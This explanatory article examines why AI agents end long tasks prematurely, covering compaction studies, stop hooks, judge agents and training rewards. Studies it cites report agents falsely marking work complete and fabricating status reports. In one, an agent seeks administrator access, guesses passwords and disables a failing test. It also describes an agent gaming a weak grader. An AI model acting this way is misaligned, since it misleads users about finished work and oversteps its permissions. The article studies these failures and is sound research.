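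Every later session works on one feature. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of Anthropic's post, and Prabaker and Wilson both describe the routine:

1. The agent reads the progress file and the recent commits.
2. It starts the app and checks that the basics work, for example by sending a chat message and waiting for a reply.
3. It picks one feature that is still marked as failing.
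4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a real browser.
5. If the feature works, the agent commits the code, changes the mark to "passing" and updates the progress file.
6. The session ends, and the harness starts another if any features are still failing.

An agent that opens the list and finds 140 features marked as failing has a reason not to declare the project finished. The routine also keeps each session short, so the agent rarely gets near the end of its context window. If this harness produced longer runs than compaction did, the short sessions, the list or both could be the cause.

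The list helps only if the agent marks it accurately. Anthropic found that Claude tended to mark features as complete after a few tests of the code, without trying them as a user would. Giving Claude a browser for testing helped a lot, but the browser tool couldn't show it certain pop-up alerts, and features that used them stayed buggier. Because agents might also shorten the list, Anthropic stored it in JSON, a strict data format that Claude was less likely to overwrite than an ordinary text document, and firmly told it not to remove or edit the tests.

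Wilson said a detailed list also has a drawback, because the first session could set out hundreds of features and commit later sessions to mistaken design decisions. ZenML notes that Anthropic reported "dramatic" improvements without giving completion rates, costs per feature or a comparison with a simpler set-up.

Prabaker recommends keeping two handoff documents. One is a dated log of what the agent tried, which bugs came up, which fixes worked and what state the code is in. The other describes the project and its files. The log should include failed attempts, because an agent starting a new session can see the current code but not which approaches have already failed.

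### How much does compaction lose?

Several 2026 studies measured how compaction affects an agent's work. For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had a model summarize the history in about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and the original task instructions, which were kept word for word. It could take no more actions than the original run had taken after that point.

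On average, the agent now solved 56.7% of the tasks. With the best of the twelve summarising models, Claude Opus 5, it solved 68.5%.

The test is harsher than ordinary compaction in some respects. The coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, so a note a tenth as long was very short, and no real harness would have compacted runs of that length. The limit on actions also means that any detour makes the agent fail. The results are therefore better evidence of which kinds of lost information harm an agent's work than of how often a normal session fails.

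Chen and colleagues also tested the agents without any summary. A coding agent's edits stay in its files, but a search agent's findings exist only in its context.

| Point of compaction | Coding: files only | Coding: files and summary | Search: no summary | Search: summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% of the way through | 66.7% | 64.0% | 26.9% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 72.7% | 15.4% | 42.6% |
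| 75% | 71.9% | 86.1% | 7.4% | 34.6% |

An agent that lost all memory of its earlier work late in a coding task still succeeded 72% of the time by continuing from the edited files. In search tasks, agents at a similarly late stage succeeded only about a third of the time, even with a summary. Agents completed 86.9% of the coding tasks in which they had changed a file before the context was cut, compared with 53.0% of the others. This supports Anthropic's reliance on commits and files, since an agent can continue from saved work even if the summary is poor.

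Min and Chen ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps. The agent solved 84.1% of the tasks with its full history and 76.8% with OpenClaw's compaction. The share of tasks it solved on all three runs fell further, from 78.6% to 64.3%.

The agents with compaction also took more steps, 18.6 on average against 12.1. Compaction seems to make agents redo work more often than it makes them quit, since quitting should have lowered the average.

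Salle and colleagues found that compaction did less damage on much longer tasks. They had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild software from scratch and train small language models, and they varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times in a run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 38% on reproducing research papers at 160,000 tokens and about 60% at 260,000 and above.

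Salle and colleagues think these benchmarks make compaction look better than it is. The goal never changes, and progress is saved on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary drops by rereading its files. The sample was also small, with a few tasks from each benchmark and two runs per setting.

The research-paper test can't show whether compaction leads to early stops, because the harness didn't allow them. Agents on that benchmark tend to quit early, so whenever a model sent a message without a tool call, the harness sent back a prompt to take the next step and a reminder that plenty of time was left.

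### How a summary can cause an early stop

A summary can make an agent stop early in two main ways. It can leave out something that still needs doing, or it can record as settled something the agent hadn't confirmed.

Suppose the summary at step 49 of the migration reads, "Migrated the data-access files to the new library. All tests pass." That could be accurate for the first 16 files. But if the harness has also summarised the user's first message, the context no longer includes the total of 40 files, and the agent may finish the file it has open and report success. The summary could also list files 1 to 16 as done when file 12 still fails a test and the agent meant to return to it. The agent will then probably migrate the other 24 files and never go back to file 12.

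Chen and colleagues give a real example of the second kind. The agent had to identify a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s by merging a girls' school and a boys' school, and then name the girls' school. Just before the cut, it had come across Emmanuel College in Australia, which was formed by a merger in the right period but has a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent took another 31 actions to find the right answer, a convent school that became part of Veritas College in South Africa.

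The twelve models summarised this same history differently. One headed its summary "Answer Identified", and another concluded that all the main clues matched. Given either summary, the agent submitted the wrong school after two actions. Other summaries noted that the name was Hebrew, but most agents that read them chose a different wrong school. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, in one case because the agent found a web page that reproduced the question.

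The agent that stopped after two actions did so because it had read, in what looked like its own notes, that the search was over. It still had 29 actions left and enough space in its context window.

Chen and colleagues had a model label the errors in summaries that led to failure. The summary had presented an open guess as settled in 56.7% of the runs where the agent stopped early with a wrong result, compared with 46.0% of the runs that used up all their actions. Lost or wrong information about progress was also more common in the early stops (55.2% against 44.6%), while missing facts were equally common in both groups. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 67 early stops, so these gaps could partly be chance.

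Across all failed runs, the agent repeated finished work in 54.8% of cases and skipped unfinished work in 9.8%. In search tasks that were already three quarters done, 96% of failures came from running out of actions. So a poor summary usually leads an agent to repeat work, and less often to stop early. The tight limit on actions makes this pattern look stronger than it would be in practice, since an agent with more actions might have repeated its work and then finished.

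Min and Chen traced failures to particular lines in OpenClaw's summaries. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed an instruction in the summary. In 15 of them, the summary had changed the meaning of the user's request. In one, a user wanted to send a friend only the movie titles the friend had asked for, but the summary's to-do item was to send the whole list, and the agent did. At most six of the 29 involved a partial result presented as complete.

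The entries about remaining work were the least reliable. The model that checked them found no basis in tool results or the previous summary for 67.7% of to-do items and 86.1% of entries listing the user's pending requests, compared with 3.4% of names, numbers and other exact identifiers. These figures are upper limits because the model was strict. An item without such a basis may still be correct, since it may restate the user's request, but it is the summariser's own inference, and the agent reads it alongside facts that its tools returned.

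Min and Chen then deleted every unsupported entry from the summary before the agent saw it. The share of tasks solved on all three runs rose by between 2.1% and 8.9%, depending on the model and benchmark. Their agents still had the user's full original request. In a harness that summarises the request too, deleting to-do items could remove the only record of the remaining work.

Compaction may be especially likely to drop instructions about when to stop. Salle and colleagues checked which of the 269 instructions users gave in 44 real coding sessions survived the next compaction. Descriptions of what to build, such as "move these files to the new library", disappeared 6.2% of the time. Instructions about what to leave alone disappeared 36.8% of the time, and instructions about how to work, such as "don't stop until the whole test suite passes", disappeared 35.9% of the time. The study didn't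 measure whether agents that lost such an instruction stopped sooner.

These losses also build up over repeated summaries. In the software-rebuilding task, the agents had three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original program. The first summary omitted about one of the three on average, and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep any constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

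One possible safeguard is to keep the full record where the agent can return to it. Anthropic's hosted agent service now logs every event in a session outside the context window, on the grounds that nobody can predict which details later steps will need. Salle and colleagues tried a version of this in OpenCode, saving the whole conversation to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. On the research papers, the two newer models scored about the same as before, but GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 38% to about 24%.

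A saved record helps only if the agent reads it, and an agent whose summary lists all 40 files as migrated has little reason to. Separate files that record what has passed may work better because the harness can make every session read them first.

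## Can instructions or outside checks keep an agent from finishing early?

The easiest remedy is to add a few sentences to the prompt. In October 2025, Anthropic warned developers that Claude might try to wrap up its work as it neared the context limit. It supplied a paragraph to add to the prompt when the harness compacts the conversation or lets the agent save notes to files. The paragraph tells Claude that the window will compact automatically, so it can work indefinitely and should "not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns". It also tells Claude to save its progress before the window refreshes.

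Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, still includes the paragraph almost word for word and covers models up to Fable 5.2. Cognition first saw the problem in Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since retired from its own platforms.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to hand off, or trims its own work, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic therefore recommends hiding the count or adding a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining." In 2025, it had described the count as something that helped Claude keep working. The new advice also partly conflicts with task budgets, a feature that deliberately gives newer models a countdown.

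Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* contains a longer set of instructions for finishing a task, but only one sentence concerns context: "Do not stop because the context or session is long." Most of the rest addresses a different kind of early stop, in which the model writes "Next, I'll …" or asks permission for a step the user already requested, but makes no tool call, so the harness ends the turn. Anthropic attributes much of the effect to the opening sentence, which tells the model that the user isn't watching. As a side effect, the model may ask fewer questions about ambiguous requests.

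Anthropic doesn't report completion rates with and without any of these instructions. The closest controlled evidence is for a different instruction. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 ways of getting agents to check their work, using seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. A short instruction in the system prompt to run the finished work and fix any defects raised the share of solved tasks by 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. When the same text was in the user's message, the share rose by 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and fell by 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified.

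An instruction not to stop is also safer in the system prompt, because harnesses normally keep that prompt word for word through compaction. Salle and colleagues found that instructions in the user's messages often disappear during compaction.

### The instruction has to be true

Suppose a developer adds the 2025 paragraph to a harness that doesn't compact, and runs the 40-file migration in a 200,000-token window. The window fills at step 60, with 20 files finished. Step 61 fails, and the session ends without a closing message. An agent that knew the limit was real could have stopped after step 57, with 19 files finished and 9,000 tokens left for handoff notes. The false instruction gets one more file finished but leaves no notes, and in a research task it could lose everything the agent had found.

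The paragraph instructs the agent to save its state as the limit approaches. But most current Claude models get no automatic token count, so the agent may not know when the limit is near.

The reassurance for Fable 5 that it has "ample context" has a similar weakness. It is accurate at step 10 but wrong at step 58, so a harness without compaction would have to remove the sentence as the window fills.

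### Refusing the stop

An instruction leaves the decision to the model. A harness can take part of that decision away by attaching a script, called a stop hook, to the moment when the agent tries to finish. In Claude Code it works like this:

1. The agent writes a closing message with no tool call.
2. The harness runs the script and passes it details of the session.
3. The script checks something, for example by running the project's tests.
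4. If the check passes, the turn ends. If it fails, the script returns "block" and a reason, and the agent resumes work with that reason in its context.

In the migration, if the agent reported success at step 47, a script would search for the old library, find it in 24 files, and send the agent back to work with that number.

The test-running hook published on claudefa.st can send an agent back to work only once, although the site says that Claude "literally cannot stop responding until tests pass". The script first checks a flag that is true when a hook has already sent Claude back to work, and if the flag is set, it lets the agent stop. Anthropic recommends this check so that a session can't run forever. The migrating agent could be sent back, finish its sixteenth file, and then stop with 24 untouched.

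The same script crashes if the tests take longer than 60 seconds. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), when a hook fails, the action goes ahead by default on most events. If the stop event follows that default, an agent with a test suite slower than 60 seconds could always stop without passing the tests.

A better limit depends on progress. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes loops with named stopping conditions. One example is a loop that raises a project's test coverage. It ends when coverage is complete, after two rounds without progress, or at a maximum number of turns. For the migration, the hook could keep blocking the agent's attempts to finish as long as the number of files using the old library falls between attempts.

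*StateM* (2026) describes a hook for Codex and Claude Code that returns a list of unmet obligations, and lets the agent stop if it has explicitly recorded that something outside its control is blocking the work. According to the paper, the hook reduced premature stops, but a hook can't guarantee that the agent will succeed or even stop, because the agent may repeat the same useless repair.

Developers also use restart loops, in which a hook or script keeps giving the agent the same task. This is known as the "Ralph Wiggum" method, after a character in *The Simpsons*. In one version, each round starts with a fresh context.

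Early wrap-up then does little harm, as with any harness that always starts another session. Suppose the migrating agent quits at step 47 in every session, and each new session spends three steps finding its place. The first session finishes 15 files, the second 14 and the third the remaining 11. An agent that used its full window would also have needed three sessions. The loop works only if something other than the agent decides when to stop restarting it.

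### What decides that the work is done?

A test suite or checklist can make that decision, but only if it can report a failure. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an audit that found four checks that couldn't. One release test compared a program's output with a list of expected items. When the program crashed, it printed nothing, so nothing contradicted the list and the test passed. The migration check has the same weakness, since a search run in the wrong folder also finds no trace of the old library. The auditors fixed their test and confirmed that it now fails on a deliberately broken program.

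Tests can also pass on faulty work. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared the tests that coding agents ran themselves with tests hidden from them. In about 30% of runs where an agent's own tests passed, the hidden tests failed. A hook that accepts the agent's own tests as proof would approve many of those runs.

If an agent keeps a to-do list, the harness can check it for unfinished items. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gets a reminder if it tries to finish with items left on its list. This catches an agent that forgets part of its plan, but not one whose plan left out some of the work.

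### A second agent as judge

Some work has no simple test, so developers have another agent judge it. Anthropic did this in its March 2026 application-building harness because agents asked to grade their own work tended to praise it, even when it was plainly mediocre.

The evaluator had the same tendency at first. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. He needed several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable, and even then the evaluator missed faults in deeply nested features.

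Anthropic made the evaluator's verdict harder to skew by having the builder and the evaluator agree on what "done" meant before each stage of work. One stage had 27 criteria. Each grading category had a minimum score, and a stage failed if any category fell below its minimum.

A single agent asked to build a video-game maker produced an attractive app whose games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced playable games but cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison used only one prompt, and it doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution because the harness also had a planning agent. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on tasks the builder could already do reliably, though it still helped on harder parts.

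In a broader comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the separate critic was a cheaper model that started with a fresh context, ran its own checks and returned its findings to the coding agent. The table shows average changes relative to agents with no added checks, which solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

| Method | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to no added checks |
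| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction in the system prompt | +3.3 points | +3.9 points | 0.94–1.08 times |
| Ask the agent to inspect its changes when it tries to finish | +0.7 | +0.5 | Not listed |
| Reject the finish and tell the agent to continue (three versions) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.76 times |
| Separate critic (four versions) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25 times |

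With so few tasks, gaps of a point or two mean little, and results for single models varied widely. The difference in extra work is clearer. Rejecting the finish gives the agent no new information, and the agent typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps on Terminal-Bench. The critic could point to a specific failure. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max converted a program from the old language COBOL, and its version passed the model's own checks. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result, which broke the output format. The agent fixed the problem and passed. Without the critic, the same model had declared success and failed.

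The critic's success is consistent with Anthropic's trouble with its evaluator. Anthropic's evaluator had to decide whether the faults it found were serious enough to fail the work, and it became lenient when making that decision. A critic that sends every finding back has less opportunity to excuse a fault.

Zhang and colleagues counted solved tasks, so their gains include repaired mistakes as well as work an agent would have left undone. In at least one case, on a task that involved logging requests to a web server, Qwen3.7-Max stopped early with its plan unfinished. When the harness reminded it to check its work after edits, it went on to test the server and passed.

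### What pushing on costs

Agents often keep working longer than they need to, even when nothing forces them to. Yang and colleagues replayed about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and scored the code at intermediate points. In one harness, Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its code first passed the tests. Those commands accounted for 42% of the cost of the runs, and in 80–87% of the runs the agent then submitted the code it already had. In another harness, such commands accounted for 66% of the cost.

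In a repeat experiment, stopping the agent when the tests had passed twice on the same code cut the cost by 22.8%, but the agent solved one percentage point fewer tasks. The uncertainty was too large to rule out a drop of more than two points.

Whether the extra work helps depends on the model and the harness. Among the runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its code after two passes, it broke correct code more often than it fixed incorrect code, by about 18 runs in every 100, so stopping earlier would have raised its score slightly. For Qwen3.6-27B in the second harness, later changes fixed more than they broke, by about 8 runs in every 100, so the same stopping rule would have lowered its score by 2.8 points. A developer can't tell from an agent's final answers alone whether its later changes help or hurt.

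Asking the agent whether it is done isn't reliable either. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen at its first passing test whether to submit, it agreed in only 6–7% of cases, though the code was already correct in most of the cases where it continued.

Checks can also damage finished work. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Kimi K2.7 Code published test content when asked to recheck a website, left it in place, and failed a task that it had passed without the request. Anthropic warns that instructions to verify make Opus 5 check too much, and recommends deleting them for that model.

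The harm of forcing an agent to continue is harder to see when the work has no clear right answer. In Anthropic's design experiments, later versions of a web page were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Saving a copy at each round would let a person return to an earlier version. An agent forced to continue also does its last work when its context is fullest or has been summarised most often, which is when it is most likely to have lost an earlier decision.

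Agents waste the most steps on tasks they can't finish. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles in otherwise solvable repair tasks, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change, and gave eight models 80 steps each. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents almost always found enough evidence to know this, typically within about eight steps, but about a third still used all 80.

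In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence to stop by step 5, but it kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator access and disabled the failing test. Every unsafe request the researchers detected, such as guessing a password, came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. A hook that blocks an agent from finishing until the tests pass would add pressure in this situation, since the agent could satisfy the hook by disabling the tests.

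Harnesses can automatically catch the simplest loops. The terminal agent that checks its to-do list also detects repeated tool calls with the same arguments. At the third repeat, it blocks the call and inserts a warning. If the agent tries again, it pauses and asks the user.

### When stopping is right, and what to report

An agent should stop when only someone else can remove the obstacle, or when the next step is destructive and the user hasn't approved it. It should also stop if the harness can't free up space in the context window, while there is still enough left to write notes. A nearly full window is a poor reason to stop if the harness will compact it.

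Agents stop more sensibly when they have an acceptable way to stop. Chen and colleagues added a tool for requesting human help, with instructions on when to use it. The share of blocked runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. However, a few agents asked for help with temporary faults that would have cleared on a retry, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool.

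On the request form, agents were supposed to give the obstacle, the evidence, what they had tried, the help they needed and the condition for resuming. They almost always named the obstacle and the help, but 35.7% of the requests only partly described the agent's progress and what it had tested, which the next person or session needs in order to continue.

Anthropic's instructions for its Fable models address that gap. The agent should finish every part that isn't blocked, state exactly what it left out and why, and check each claim of progress against a tool result from the session. Anthropic reports that the last instruction nearly eliminated invented status reports in its tests, but gives no figures.

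If the migrating agent had to stop after step 50, a useful report would state that files 1 to 16 are migrated and pass their tests, file 17 is edited but untested, and files 18 to 40 are untouched. It would name those files, give the naming rule from file 3 and explain why the agent stopped. If the report said only "The migration is mostly complete", the agent would have to work all of that out again in the next session.

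## Why would a model learn to stop early?

A model may learn to stop early during training, particularly reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the average score, so the model can pick up habits its developers never intended.

### Training that charges for length

Long runs are expensive, so developers often give them lower scores in training. In the NVIDIA study, Kimi K3 compacted its history early, and Devoto and colleagues suggest that penalties for overly long runs may have taught it to save tokens. Moonshot AI, the model's developer, reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that it used reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model should put in. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, each training problem came with a token budget, and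 any run that exceeded it scored −1. Moonshot began with large budgets and then shrank them to produce versions that used fewer tokens.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a research agent already has a guess with a 20% chance of being right. If it keeps going, it will either find the right answer or run over the budget. The table compares its average reward for stopping and for continuing. The last column uses a milder rule, in which an overrun earns nothing.

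| Chance of finishing within the budget | Answer now | Keep going, overrun earns −1 | Keep going, overrun earns 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

With the −1 rule, guessing scores higher on average than continuing whenever the chance of finishing is below 60%. Below 50%, even a blank answer does.

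K3 doesn't behave as if it learned this lesson too well, though. Neurohive reports that K3's average number of tool-call steps and its scores both rose during reinforcement learning. In the NVIDIA study, K3 mostly compacted and kept working after the warning, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 gave its final answer. Unless a token budget for the whole run counts the history that the harness resends, it also gives a model little reason to compact, because writing a summary uses tokens. Running K3 at different effort levels could help test whether the penalty caused its early compaction. If it did, K3 should compact later at maximum effort, where its training budgets were largest.

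Other developers subtract a little for every step or token. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) describes an agent that searches a collection of images, with this reward:

reward = score − λ × length of the run

If a right answer scores 1 and each step subtracts λ, another step is worth taking only when it raises the chance of success by more than λ. At λ = 0.02 the agent made shorter searches and was about as accurate as with no penalty. At λ = 0.05 its accuracy fell, as we would expect if some of the steps it dropped would each have raised its chance of success by 3 or 4 percentage points.

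A step penalty that suits short searches would be too high for the 40-file migration. At 0.02 a step, the penalty for the full 120 steps would be 2.4, so a perfect migration would score −1.4, while an agent that did nothing would score 0.

Many recent training recipes penalize length only in successful runs, so a short wrong answer scores no better than a long wrong one. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) compares each successful run with other successful attempts at the same problem and lowers the score of the long ones. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on a small coding model, describes a penalty that starts once a run passes a set number of tokens and then grows slowly.

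Even so, a penalty on successful runs can shorten an agent's search. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained an agent to find faults in competition programs by writing inputs that break them. They subtracted 0.6 from the reward for successful runs that were much longer than the others, but only on problems that the agent solved fairly often. When they left the penalty on throughout training, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and the agent broke 59.1% of the faulty programs instead of 62.3%. They switched to alternating periods with and without the penalty.

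*Kevin* (2025) reports the most extreme result, for a model that writes code for graphics chips. When trained with a length penalty from an earlier Kimi model, the model had stopped writing out any reasoning after 10 training steps. Its reward also collapsed, so the problem would have been noticed before release. A three-point loss, like the one Deng and colleagues measured, would be much easier to miss.

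These experiments show that penalties can make agents do less. They don't explain why an agent would hurry mainly near the end of its window, because a penalty on length applies from the beginning. Cognition's fix is especially hard to explain this way. Sonnet 4.5 stopped taking shortcuts when its window appeared five times larger, although Devin's real limit and anything the model had learned about long runs in training stayed the same.

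Training at several effort levels might explain why a model stops early when its context window fills up. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the token penalty is stronger at lower effort settings. A model trained this way learns to work more briefly when the effort number in its prompt is lower. It might then respond to a falling count of remaining tokens as if someone had turned the effort down. This is a conjecture, and it would be wrong if models with no such training reacted just as strongly to a false count.

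### Runs cut off at a limit

Training runs also have limits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe in which a run that exhausts its budget ends and gets no reward for correctness. Deng and colleagues likewise gave zero reward to runs that hit their token limit. An agent trained this way might learn to hand something in before the cut-off.

The practice is well documented, but its connection to early wrap-up is a conjecture, which also assumes that an agent gets some reward for stopping early. If the grader requires all 40 migrated files, an agent that stops after 15 scores zero, the same as if it had run out of room. Similarly, the last column of the table above shows that, on research questions, an agent that loses nothing by overrunning should keep going unless its chance of finishing is below 20%.

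With partial credit, stopping early can give a higher average reward. Suppose the grader gives equal credit for each of 40 files, and an agent that fills its 200,000-token window gets nothing. Stopping after step 57, with 19 files done, gives a reward of 19/40, or 0.475. But some steps return long error logs, so suppose 30% of the agents aiming for step 57 overflow first. Their average reward is 0.7 × 0.475, or about 0.33. An agent that always stops safely at step 47, with 15 files done, gets 0.375. Training would then favour stopping with a fifth of the window empty, even for an agent that estimates its average use correctly.

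A model can learn to stop early from a weak grader alone, as Deng and colleagues saw with an agent that was not short of context. In an early version, the agent earned its reward just for judging correctly whether a program was faulty, and 85% of the training programs were. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one. The agent had learned to give the likelier verdict with almost no checking. Deng and colleagues fixed this by giving a reward of only 0.05 for a bare "faulty" verdict and reserving most of the reward for an input that broke the program.

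A fixed limit can also encourage an agent to be brief without encouraging it to quit. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) describes training in which a model answers several problems in order within one window, and unfinished problems score zero. If the model gets 80% of its finished answers right, it scores 0.64 for finishing eight of ten problems and 0.48 for finishing six. Extra reasoning lowers the score only when it leaves too little room for a later answer, and it can still raise the score when it makes an answer right.

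Some evidence goes against the cut-off explanation. Training without a length penalty made the image-search agent's runs longer, and more of them used up the budget, so the cut-off didn't teach that agent to finish in time. The Beam model's training included both a cut-off and a length penalty, and it widened the range of budgets over which extra effort improved the model's results.

The details of the rule probably matter a lot. In FrogNano's training, a run that had solved the task but hit a limit still earned 0.5. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on research agents, describes extra penalties for unsuccessful runs that idle, loop or hit a cap, but a valid run's total can't fall below zero. Both rules are gentler than K3's −1, so they give an agent less reason to stop well before the limit.

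The explanation also would not account for any model that rushes even though its training harness always compacted the context at the limit, because a full window never ended that model's runs.

### Misjudged room or effort

A model may stop because it wrongly estimates that the remaining work won't fit in its context window. In support of this, Cognition reported that Sonnet 4.5 made precise but wrong estimates of its remaining context, and the model's shortcuts disappeared when the window appeared larger. The evidence about effort is weaker, because Igbinedion and colleagues collected their effort estimates after the models had answered, and the forecasts agents make in advance are usually too low.

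A model's estimate of its remaining room can explain when it stops, but the model must also tend to stop when room seems short. Igbinedion and colleagues hypothesise that many such shifts in behaviour arise during use, when a model's perceived limits differ from its real ones. In their experiment, a modest amount of fine-tuning roughly halved complaints about length, which shows that training matters too.

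Opus 5.5 doesn't fit this explanation well. It mostly answered after NVIDIA's warning even though a live indicator showed its context use. But it could still have overestimated the remaining work.

### A response to context rot

An agent makes more mistakes late in a long session, so finishing early might be the sensible choice. Training could teach a model to do this even if the model can't tell that its work is getting worse. If late edits broke working code more often than they fixed faulty code, runs that stopped earlier would score higher.

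This explanation predicts that agents stop based on how much text is in the window, regardless of their estimate of the space left. Cognition's episode suggests that they stop based on that estimate instead. Opus 5.5 answered at a 64,000-token budget, far below the lengths at which developers report serious trouble.

Context rot could still contribute in sessions of several hundred thousand tokens. A researcher could test this by padding the same task with different amounts of old tool output while showing every agent the same count of remaining tokens. If the agents with more padding stopped sooner, context rot would be a better explanation than the count.

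### A habit from another harness

Behaviour that looks like quitting in one harness may be useful in another. One guess, from the Bluesky thread *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, is that Anthropic had "trained claude code into sonnet". Claude Code's helper agents communicate through files, and its compaction clears old material out of the window. In that environment, a model would benefit from writing things down and summarising aggressively near the limit.

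In another harness, the same summary could end the job. If the model writes it as an ordinary message with no tool call, the agent will seem to be reporting that the migration is finished when it was only saving its notes.

This explanation accounts for Sonnet 4.5's unprompted notes and summaries better than the others do. But the thread is an outsider's guess based on the model's behaviour. The guess also doesn't easily explain why Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early in the application-building harness that Anthropic's own engineers made, or why it cut corners with plenty of context left.

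Moonshot seems to have guarded against such habits. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes training that switched among five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, so that the model wouldn't memorise any one harness's tool names and prompt formats. K3 did keep working in NVIDIA's harness, which is consistent with this explanation, although the two models' training surely differed in many other ways. A direct test would run the same model on the same tasks in the harness it was trained in and in an unfamiliar one, with identical limits and notices. If it quit equally often in both, a habit carried over from training in one harness couldn't be the cause.

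### Is "anxiety" the right word?

In the essay *The model that learned to worry*, fischerafael takes the comparison with human anxiety seriously but not literally. The essay describes anxiety as an alarm that goes off too early because missing a real threat is worse than a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 similarly overreacted to scarcity before it was real, but fischerafael points out that the model has no nervous system and no drive to preserve itself.

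The comparison fits the migration calculations above rather well. When an overflow loses all the work and an early stop loses only a few files, a safety margin makes sense, and a model trained under such rules would behave like an oversensitive alarm. But the calculations also show why some people find the word "anxiety" misleading. The margin comes from the scoring and doesn't require anything like worry inside the model. A habit of saving notes for compaction is even easier to explain without worry. "Anxiety" suggests a single, emotional cause, and it may lead developers to reassure a model when they should be fixing a wrong counter or a message that ends the loop by mistake.

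Literally describing early stopping as an emotion would require evidence from inside the model. Researchers would have to find an internal state that grows stronger as the model is told it has less context left, even when the session length stays the same. Strengthening that state would have to make agents stop sooner, and weakening it make them keep working. The same state would also have to appear in other threatening situations, since otherwise there would be no reason to name it after an emotion.

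In one coding session from Anthropic's research on emotion concepts, the internal pattern for "desperate" became active as Sonnet 4.5 noted its token use. This hints that running low on tokens may produce something like desperation, but one session can't separate the effect of a low count from that of a long, difficult job. A better test would show the model true and false counts of its remaining tokens in copies of the same session, then weaken the pattern and count the files left undone. Even a clear result would show only that the model has a state that works somewhat like desperation.

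### What changed between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5?

The idea that models stop early because they misjudge how much context they have left easily fits the fact that Opus 4.5 almost stopped wrapping up early. Opus 4.5 apparently didn't get a running count of tokens, so it had less to misread and no small number to trigger any learned reaction.

The training explanations also fit if Anthropic made the relevant change, such as lightening a length penalty, allowing longer runs before a cut-off, or letting training runs continue through compaction. A carried-over habit could have faded if Opus 4.5 trained in more harnesses. Context rot is harder to fit, because Opus 4.5 would have had to perform much more steadily late in a session, and that still wouldn't explain Cognition's episode.

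Anthropic's accounts of the change discuss the harness but not how the company scored long runs of either model. An outsider would need to know the reward for an unfinished run, the limits on run length, and whether training included compaction or the token notices. More thorough testing of the finished models can't supply that information, because several different training histories could produce the same behaviour. Further tests are also harder now that Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms.

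The company could settle much of this question by training two copies of one model with a single training rule changed between them, such as the reward for running out of tokens. Outside researchers could do the same with a small open model, then give both copies false token counts during the 40-file migration. Their experiment would show whether such a rule can make a model finish early, but not whether one did so in Sonnet 4.5.
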